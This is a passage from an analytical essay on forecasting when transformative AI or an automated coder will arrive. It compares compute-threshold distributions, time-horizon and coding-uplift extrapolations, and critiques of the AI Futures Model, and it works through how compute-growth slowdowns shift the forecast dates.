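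Another dispute is over what the 12 OOM argument implies for the near term, since nobody expected to gain 12 OOM soon. In the discussion under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, one of the reviewers argued that a plan for making something with $10^12 is no reason to think that $10^6 would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that if the highest requirements become less likely, all the remaining ones should become more likely in proportion. Another participant gave a counterexample with two coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3, and proportional rescaling would then raise the chance of a 1 from 50% to 67%, but the chance is still 50% because the second coin gives no information about the first.

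The counterexample shows that proportional rescaling needs a justification, but the probabilities involved are small. In the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture, about 7% of the probability lies at or below 10^29 FLOP, 6 OOM above GPT-3. Proportional rescaling raises this to 11%, whereas putting all the extra probability between 10^29 and 10^35 leaves it at 7%.

Kokotajlo wanted a much larger change, with about as much probability in the first 6 OOM as in the next 6. He argued that someone who gives 80% to the first 12 OOM but only 20% to the first 6 needs an implausibly steep distribution. But a bell curve centered at 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3.6 OOM gives those probabilities without a sudden drop, and it is slightly wider than Barnett's personal distribution. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about whether 10^35 FLOP is enough than about how much less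 might be enough.

### What the forecasting tournament asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks, many of them from fields other than AI. Its questions covered the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms, but not how much compute transformative AI would need. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* therefore keeps Cotra's threshold distribution and replaces only the input trend in her model.

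| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, did the same with Epoch AI's model, using the default inputs of the time.

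| Model and source of inputs | Median date | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, her inputs | 2050 | 46% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters | about 2090 | 20% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% |
| Direct Approach, experts | 2052 | 49% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters | 2065 | 38% |

These shifts of 16 to 40 years come entirely from the input trend, mainly from slower growth in spending. The threshold still matters because, as Hadshar points out, transformative AI could arrive very soon even with the superforecasters' inputs if the threshold is low enough.

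They were even more sceptical when asked directly. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the median expert 16%. Cotra's model gives about 35% by then with the superforecasters' inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. The superforecasters may have believed in a very high threshold, or they may have rejected the models altogether. Their low forecast could also reflect the survey's definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, something capable AI might not achieve.

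Some answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. If Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4 is right, the $35 million forecast for 2024 was already too low before the tournament closed.

Kokotajlo did ask about the threshold, in a poll attached to his post. He had expected many respondents to put the probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough at 10%, 20% or 50%, but they all agreed with him. He later met several people who would have answered below 80%. Readers who choose to answer a poll attached to a persuasive essay are a poor sample, and Epoch AI's internal polls drew on a single organisation. A better survey would fix the capability and the base year of the algorithms in advance, then ask a varied group for several percentiles of the threshold.

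### How wide to be, and whether to use one distribution

The methods agree more about the middle of the range than about the next few orders of magnitude. This table shows what each distribution implies once runs up to 10^25 FLOP have failed, using simple truncation and ignoring the differences of up to three years in base year:

| Distribution | 10^28 FLOP is enough | 10^35 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
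| Cotra's mixture, bell-curve version | 4% | 51% |
| Barnett's personal distribution | 8% | 84% |
| Direct Approach, before the five-sevenths correction | 9% | 47% |
| Log-uniform up to 10^45 | 15% | 50% |
| Log-uniform up to 10^35 | 30% | 100% |

Widening a distribution makes both very low and very high thresholds more probable, so it is not automatically more cautious. Doubling the standard deviation of Barnett's distribution to 6 OOM raises the probability that 10^28 FLOP is enough from 8% to 15% and lowers the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough from 84% to 65%. Someone preparing for transformative AI within a few years and someone planning for the 2040s would disagree about which version is more cautious. Forecasters should base the width on identifiable sources of error, such as the judge's slowdown or the constants in a scaling law, and check what it implies for both tails.

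Forecasters can instead keep several distributions and report the range of their answers, as some climate researchers have done with experts' probabilities. A forecaster who can't choose between upper ends of 10^35 and 10^45 would report a 15% to 30% chance that the threshold lies within the next 3 OOM. This range shows that the answer depends on the upper end. Averaging the two distributions gives 22.5%, which looks the same as an estimate based on plenty of data.

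A range of probabilities depends on bounds that someone has to choose. If the upper end could be any number, the lowest probability in the range falls to zero and the forecast no longer rules out much. A range can also leave a decision open. For example, if a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 20%, a range of 15% to 30% doesn't settle whether to take it. Davidson published low, central and high estimates along with a weighted combination. For the threshold, the separate distributions better describe what forecasters know, and the weighted combination is useful when a decision or a date requires a single number.

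## Estimating the threshold from benchmark trends

The AI Futures Model extrapolates from the trend in AI models' programming ability to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a company's coding staff. Threshold estimates based on biological comparisons or broad priors, by contrast, don't depend on what current models can do.

The threshold is one part of a larger simulation with three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of a company's coding, which speeds up experiments and the search for better algorithms. This stage ends with the AC. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times with different parameter values, and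 the thresholds from all the runs form a distribution. Only some of the parameter values come from data, and the developers call the rest intuitive guesses.

### From time horizons to compute

The trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, or estimates how long they would take, then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rates against the human times. A model's 80% time horizon is the human working time at which its curve passes through 80%. AI Futures Project also requires the AI to finish as quickly as a typical engineer who does such work, using no more than a proportionate share of the company's computers.

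METR plots time horizons against release dates, while the AI Futures Model uses the log of effective compute. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a trend measured by date would slow because investment and hiring can't keep growing at their current rates into the 2030s, but AI that helps with research could speed it up. A trend measured against effective compute should be less affected by either change.

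Suppose the leading model has an 80% horizon of 2 hours and took 10^27 FLOP to train. Horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026. Effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, the working figure from earlier, so each doubling currently takes 0.37 OOM.

If an AC needs a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), the current horizon must grow by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. At 0.37 OOM per doubling, that takes 3.7 OOM, which puts the threshold at 10^30.7 FLOP with today's algorithms.

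The AI Futures Model usually assumes that each doubling takes less compute than the one before. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a defence of an earlier version, gives the formula. If the first doubling takes τ OOM, the second takes d × τ, the third d² × τ and so on, so n doublings take

τ × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The first doubling of the horizon takes τ OOM of effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before. When d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount and growth is exponential. When d is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after a total of τ / (1 − d) OOM. With Lifland's median of 0.92 for d, the ten doublings take 2.6 OOM, and the threshold drops to 10^29.6 FLOP.

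The next table shows how many more OOM the example needs for other horizons and curves.

| Required 80% horizon | d = 1 (exponential) | d = 0.92 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 125 years | 6.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Infinite | never | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The assumed growth rate of effective compute doesn't change the forecast date if the forecaster uses the same rate to convert dates into compute and to project compute forward. If the rate were higher, say 2 OOM a year, each doubling would take more OOM and the threshold would be higher, but compute would also grow faster and reach it on the same date. Until August 2026, AI Futures Project converted dates into compute as if AI weren't yet speeding up research, but included the speedup when projecting forward. By its own account, this would have made the AC date too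 early.

### Guessing the horizon and the curve

The forecaster has to guess how long a horizon is enough and how the trend will change, instead of guessing a number of FLOP. Lifland told AXRP that these were probably the method's two biggest limitations.

METR's data can't settle the first question, because no company has yet replaced its coders. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. Lifland estimated 125 years. In the exponential column of the table, one month and 125 years are nearly 4 OOM apart.

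In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the faster doubling probably accounts for most of that shift. In the example with d at 0.92, it brings the date forward by almost a year, and the lower requirement brings it forward by less than three months. Lifland's median moved further, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change to his required horizon.

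The shape of the curve can matter much more. When Kokotajlo replaced his faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one and kept everything else the same, his forecast for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential curve gave 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing d alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

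Lifland now puts 90% probability on faster-than-exponential growth, up from 45% in the original model. He argues that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the curve has to become vertical at some point, and Lifland expects it to bend upward gradually before that point. He also thinks the skills needed for long tasks carry over better between tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with almost any long project.

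These are reasons to expect d to be below 1, but they don't determine its value. To choose one, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various doublings would be, without checking what his answers implied for d, and then looked for a value that fit them reasonably well. He also gave some weight to past data, and a value as low as 0.7 fits that data poorly. He isn't entirely happy with the formula, because he intuitively expects the bend to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and the formula makes growth speed up too much before that.

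The developers measure horizons relative to people, so an infinite horizon means that the AI succeeds often enough at every task a person could finish, however long the person takes. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's December 2025 post objected that a finite machine must have a finite horizon. The reader argued that a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, because few engineers do more than ten years of actual coding in a career, and that even one month might be enough.

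Lifland tested this idea by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing a task in the normal time, a sped-up coder who could make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success would have an 87% chance, above the 80% requirement. But real attempts at the same task probably aren't independent, since a coder who misunderstands the problem may fail every time.

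Daniel Filan raised another difficulty on AXRP, which is that METR takes its human times from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI does it 30% of the time, the AI is far better than people at that task. Yet a set of such tasks would give the AI a 50% horizon of less than an hour. So an AI could be superhuman and still have a finite measured horizon, which weakens the argument that METR's curve must become vertical.

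Someone who rejects infinite horizons won't necessarily forecast a later date. In the example, meeting a one-month requirement with exponential growth takes 2.3 OOM, less than the 2.6 OOM it takes to meet a one-year requirement with d = 0.92.

Another commenter thought the required horizon should be lower because METR tested most models with basic software tools, and better tools could break a long project into short pieces and check each one. Lifland replied that METR had since tried other tools and was somewhat more confident in its results, but agreed that the concern was valid and that he might have been wrong to leave it out.

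### titotal's criticism

The best-known criticism of the method is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025). It critiques the model's April 2025 predecessor, which AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about a year of automating coding. That predecessor forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the AC.

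titotal objected most to the faster-than-exponential curve. The 2025 model set d at 0.9 and the current doubling time at 4.5 months, before allowing for AI's help with research. The doublings then add up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by 2029. This happens whether the current horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond, and titotal took that as a sign that the curve was badly chosen.

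The developers replied that a model with a nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. A forecaster who lowers the current horizon should therefore lengthen the current doubling time too. I think this answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends heavily on d, and the data do little to narrow down its value. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The developers agreed that many different curves fit the past data. They said they relied more on the conceptual arguments, and that they should originally have put more than 45% on faster-than-exponential growth.

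titotal also ran the model backwards and got results that didn't match history. For some past years, it implied that AI had been slowing research down. The developers traced this to a bug. AI was supposed to speed up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. The code took the geometric mean of those numbers for the halfway point, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply it to the amount above 1, which gives 1.87.

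Fixing the bug made the median date about nine months later. After further corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

More broadly, titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about AI even if they never write down a probability. That is a good reason to build models, but since d comes largely from Lifland's intuition, this one shouldn't make anyone much more confident than Lifland was before building it. It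 is mainly useful because people who disagree can change d and see how the results change.

Kwa's solution was to leave time horizons out. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and relates automation directly to effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v).

Here f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, E is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly the share rises. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the extremes of those ranges, reaching 99% automation takes from 3 to 10 OOM more effective compute. Kwa's median date was 2032, but his threshold is no better known than the ones in the time-horizon table. He hoped measurements of how much AI speeds up real work would narrow the range.

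### Coding uplift

AI Futures Project adopted a version of that idea in August 2026. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help and an uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The simple version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D),

where u₀ is the current uplift, D is the doubling time and t is the time from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20 for the AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the update's publication on August 16, 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

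| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to the AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. The current uplift matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

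The doubling time has weaker support. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He reasoned that employees probably exaggerate their uplift, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. However, the first survey figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the increase could come from comparing different groups and kinds of average.

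The full AI Futures Model uses uplift in a more complicated way. Its coding component needs the current uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the effective compute at which AI alone can do all of them well enough to count as an AC. Forecasters using time horizons get this threshold from the extrapolated curve, but if they use uplift, they enter the current doubling time and the model calculates the threshold. At 1.1 OOM a year, Kokotajlo's 21 months correspond to 1.9 OOM of effective compute. That would put the threshold at 10^28.9 FLOP in the earlier example, below the 10^29.6 from a one-year horizon with d at 0.92.

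The required uplift is also an estimate. In the median case, the full model gives 32, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because that model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. So one of the simple uplift model's three inputs comes largely from the model it is meant to simplify.

### Revenue, and how the developers combine the methods

The third method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, its stand-in for effective compute. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If, for illustration, an AC corresponded to 100 times today's revenue, it would be 30 points away, or two years at the August pace of 15 points a year.

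The developers expect slower revenue growth than this. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the developers' median estimates of the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold. At sixfold, the same 100-fold increase would take about 2.6 years. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, and neither has much to do with whether AI can replace programmers. The forecaster still has to guess how much revenue would correspond to an AC.

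The model makes a separate forecast with each of the three methods and combines them in a weighted mixture. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the update, each chose their own weights. AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the required level is clearer than it is for horizons or revenue, and because uplift should stay closer to an exponential trend as effective compute grows, which makes the dispute over d matter less. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but METR may not be able to measure them for much longer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring them by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much more to create and to time.

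I agree with giving uplift the most weight, mainly because being wrong about the requirement by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only five months. That assumes the amount of uplift above 1 keeps growing exponentially, though, and companies have only recently had much uplift to measure.

### Whether the agreement counts as evidence

The three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which surprised the developers. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. He also compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence.

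How much this should reassure us depends on how independent the methods are. If three estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging them cuts the standard deviation by 42%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 7%.

The three methods' errors are probably strongly correlated. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and an impressive new model can affect several of their guesses at once, as Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's required horizon. The methods also use the same projection of effective compute and extend trends from the same period of fast progress. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that much of the recent speedup might come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain. In that case, all three estimates could be too early for the same reason. The comparison with *AI 2027*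 adds little independent evidence, since much the same team wrote the scenario.

The developers acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Kwa's 2032 forecast comes from outside the team, but he based his model on theirs and took its parameters partly from other forecasting models, so it isn't fully independent.

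The agreement does show that the early dates don't depend on time horizons alone. But two authors, Lifland and Halstead, still adjusted the model's output towards later dates. Lifland did so because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. A better test would have separate groups choose the parameters for each method without seeing one another's answers, and would use uplift data from more than one company.

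## Turning the threshold distribution into dates, and what the trend adds

Whichever method supplies the threshold distribution, the forecaster still has to turn powers of ten into years. For a single threshold this is what Astral Codex Ten calls "simple division". Let θ be the threshold as a power of ten, c the current level of effective compute on the same scale, and g the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The wait until the capability arrives is

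W = (θ − c) / g.

If the forecaster knows g exactly, each threshold corresponds to one date, and the distribution over dates has the same shape as the distribution over thresholds. A standard deviation of σθ OOM in the threshold becomes σθ / g years.

In this worked example, θ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4. Its 10th percentile and median nearly match those of Cotra's mixture, but it includes no separate probability for thresholds that are out of reach. The starting point is 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, so the median threshold is 12 OOM away. Cotra assumed growth of 3.6-fold (0.56 OOM) a year, but the rate since then has been about 10.7-fold (1.03 OOM) a year.

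| | Growth of 0.56 OOM a year | Growth of 1.03 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | late 2032 | early 2027 |
| Median | early 2042 | early 2032 |
| 90th percentile | 2051 | 2037 |
| Standard deviation | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | 5% | 29% |

These forecasts are made as if in 2020, so they don't include evidence of what later models could or couldn't do. Both columns use the same threshold distribution. Faster growth makes the median date ten years earlier. It also cuts the spread nearly in half, because each extra OOM in the threshold delays the date by less than 12 months at the higher growth rate and by almost 22 months at the lower one.

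The chance that the capability arrives in a given year is roughly g times the probability per OOM at the level the trend has reached. Cotra's mixture has about 9% of its probability in each OOM near its peak. That gives 5% a year at the slower rate and 9% at the faster one, so the capability probably doesn't arrive even in the most likely year.

### How much a better trend would help

Nobody knows g exactly either. For small errors Δθ in the threshold and Δg in the growth rate, the error in the wait is

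ΔW ≈ Δθ / g − (θ − c) × Δg / g².

If the two errors are independent, their variances add. With d for the median distance and σg for the standard deviation of the growth rate,

Var(W) ≈ σθ² / g² + d² × σg² / g⁴.

Suppose the forecaster using 0.56 OOM a year thinks that rate could easily be off by 20%. The threshold then contributes 7.2 years of spread and the growth rate contributes 4.3 years. The squares of these spreads add, so the total is 8.4 years. If the forecaster knew exactly how fast effective compute would grow for the next few decades, the spread would fall from 8.4 years to 7.2, and the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile would still be more than 18 years wide. Knowing the threshold exactly would instead cut the spread to 4.3 years.

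(The approximation runs slightly low, because slow growth delays a crossing by more than fast growth hastens it. If growth follows a lognormal distribution, the total comes to 8.7 years.)

The two sources of uncertainty matter equally when the two terms of the variance are equal, which happens at

σθ = d × (σg / g).

The right-hand side is the distance in OOM times the percentage error in growth. In the example that is 12 × 20%, or 2.4 OOM. Most of the uncertainty about the date comes from the trend if the threshold distribution is narrower than this, and from the threshold if it is wider.

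| Standard deviation of the threshold | Total spread in years | Spread with growth known exactly | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 4.7 | 1.8 | 62% |
| 2 OOM | 5.6 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 2.4 OOM | 6.1 | 4.3 | 29% |
| 3 OOM | 6.9 | 5.4 | 22% |
| 4 OOM | 8.4 | 7.2 | 14% |
| 5 OOM | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 6 OOM | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7% |

At 1.03 OOM a year all the spreads would be smaller, but the last column wouldn't change if the error stayed at 20%. That error also roughly matches today's disagreement about how fast effective compute is growing. Algorithmic gains of twofold to sixfold a year, on top of fivefold growth in physical compute, put g between 1.0 and 1.5, which is 20% either side of the midpoint.

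The break-even spread is smaller for a nearer threshold. In the earlier example, an Automated Coder that needed a one-year time horizon was 2.6 OOM away, and 20% of that is about 0.5 OOM. Reasonable choices of the required horizon and the shape of the curve changed that distance by several OOM. So a better estimate of compute growth would reduce the uncertainty even less for the Automated Coder's date than it would for a date based on Cotra's mixture.

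How closely past compute has followed a straight line hardly matters. If effective compute strays from its trend by 0.3 OOM (a factor of two), the crossing moves by about six months at the slower rate. Combined with the 7.2 years of uncertainty from the threshold, the total still rounds to 7.2 years. Years of growth above and below the trend largely cancel over two decades, whereas a 20% error in the average rate builds up every year. A smooth past trend is some evidence about that average, but the forecaster needs the future average.

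The variance formula assumes that the errors are independent, but sometimes they aren't. The general version subtracts 2d × Cov(θ, g) / g³. The covariance is positive for thresholds extrapolated from benchmarks, because overestimating the growth rate also raises the estimated threshold, so the two errors partly cancel. Errors in the biological estimates don't cancel this way, because the number of synapses in the brain doesn't depend on how fast data centres grow.

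### Why a wrong growth rate still does damage

Exact knowledge of the trend removes only 14% of the spread, even though switching from one growth rate to the other moves the median by ten years. The 14% assumes that the forecaster's growth rate was already about right, give or take 20%, whereas the faster rate is 85% above the slower one. Using the wrong one of these two rates multiplies every wait by the same factor, so the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile all move together.

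Dropping some of Cotra's anchor hypotheses or weighting them equally changed the median threshold by less than half an OOM, which is under a year at 0.56 OOM a year. The choice of horizon length matters more. Even with the central values in Epoch AI's summary, which are closer together than the medians used earlier, the short and medium horizons are about 2.5 OOM apart. That is more than four years at the slower rate and more than two at the faster one, so Astral Codex Ten's argument that the difference hardly matters when the total distance is 12 OOM seems too strong. But someone who had settled the horizon question in 2020 and kept the 3.6-fold annual growth rate would still have been using a trend that was far too slow.

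So when the threshold distribution is wide, refining a growth rate g that is already accurate to within 20% improves the forecast little, but an error of a factor of two in g makes it much worse. It is worth checking g roughly, by several methods, before spending much effort on the shape of the distribution.

### When growth slows

The simple division also assumes that g stays constant, but there are good reasons to expect it won't. One is construction time. Epoch AI gives the example of xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which needs around 300 megawatts; one ten times larger would typically take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion cluster, at more than 1,500 megawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, and a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Developers can shorten these times by building in phases, but if each tenfold step takes longer than the last, growth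 slows even when money is plentiful.

Compute growth may slow because spending may not keep rising at its current pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 analysis, projects that training compute will grow from roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2022 to about 4 × 10^27 for a system due in 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from spending, since the cost of a training system rises 2.35-fold a year while compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the analysis calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it calls unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028. Once spending stops growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement is left, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

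A commenter on the analysis expected a milder slowdown, to 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep making more chips and chip profit margins would shrink. The reply was that even eliminating those margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three, since prices can fall for that reason only once.

To convert thresholds into dates with two speeds, let effective compute grow by g₁ OOM a year for the first s years and by g₂ after that. Thresholds up to c + g₁ × s keep their old dates. For higher ones,

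W = s + (θ − c − g₁ × s) / g₂.

The next table applies this to the earlier bell curve, assuming growth of 1.03 OOM a year until mid-2028. By then the trend has reached 10^31.2 FLOP, and 17% of the probability lies below that level.

| Growth of effective compute, in OOM a year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Years from median to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 throughout | 2027 | 2032 | 2037 | 5 |
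| 1.03, then 0.62 | 2027 | 2034 | 2042 | 8 |
| 1.03, then 0.37 | 2027 | 2038 | 2052 | 14 |
| 1.03, then 0.26 | 2027 | 2043 | 2063 | 20 |
| 0.56 throughout | 2032 | 2042 | 2051 | 9 |

In the 0.62 row, only physical compute slows, to 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In the 0.26 row, algorithms are assumed to slow along with compute, so all growth is cut to a quarter. The 0.37 row keeps that assumption but uses the commenter's milder figure.

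The slowdown doesn't change the 10th percentile but delays the 90th by five to 26 years. In the harshest case, the annual chance of arrival drops from 6.6% to 1.6% in mid-2028 and never again exceeds 2.6%. Probability is therefore concentrated in the years before the slowdown, and the rest is spread thinly over the following decades.

The bottom two rows have almost the same median but would call for different plans, because the chances of early and late arrival differ. Someone who expects 0.56 OOM a year throughout gives the capability a 3% chance of arriving by mid-2028 and less than a 1% chance of arriving after 2060. Someone who expects fast growth followed by the harshest slowdown puts those chances at 17% and 14%.

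The date of the slowdown can matter as much as its depth. When growth falls to a quarter of its old pace, each additional year before the slowdown brings later crossings forward by three years, because it adds as much growth as four years at the slower pace. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected AI progress to lag behind compute, since developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and algorithms keep improving for a while. On that view, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 wouldn't become obvious in AI progress until around 2031 or 2032. If effective compute in the harshest row keeps its old pace until the start of 2031, the median moves from 2043 to 2035.

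A shortage of text has the opposite effect. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP could need 1,400 trillion tokens if the model uses only a small part of its network for each token. Developers might have 100 trillion, which they would have to repeat 14 times. A second 2,000-fold increase in compute would then add less effective compute than the first.

In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's forecast already included a slowdown, with training compute growing rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, as spending doubled about every two years, the price of compute halved every 2.5 years and algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement every two to three years. Those rates add up to about 0.4 OOM a year. Spending eventually stops growing at 1% of GDP, prices stop falling after 6 OOM, and algorithmic progress has a cap that depends on the biological hypothesis.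 The resulting forecast has a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile later than 2100. The 40% of probability just before the median therefore spans 21 years, while the 40% just after it spans more than 48. Part of that long tail comes from the 10% probability Cotra put on requirements above all her hypotheses, and the slowing trend stretches it further.

### A slowdown measured in time horizons

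Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a compute slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did the time horizons of its models. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as their model assumes, these two facts imply that the horizon grows as a fixed power of compute. Then

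future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

They combined this with OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the compute growth needed to reach that level comes after the slowdown begins. The 90th percentile moved further than the median in the table for the same reason.

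The key assumption is that multiplying compute by a given factor always lengthens the horizon by the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for models whose size and data were out of balance. With algorithms fixed, ten times the compute made horizons nearly three times as long.

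That is decent support over about 4 OOM, but it comes from only two families, and the line seems to flatten at the top. Allowing for the flattening increased the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. A slowdown causes a longer delay when each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. If doublings instead take less and less compute, as most of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model expect, a slowdown causes less delay, and the original figures are upper bounds.

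Their dates are outdated because they assume horizons double every seven months, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four. At the faster pace, some milestones would come before 2028 and would not be delayed. The model also leaves out human and AI research labour, though adding human staff makes little difference. With OpenAI's workforce growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

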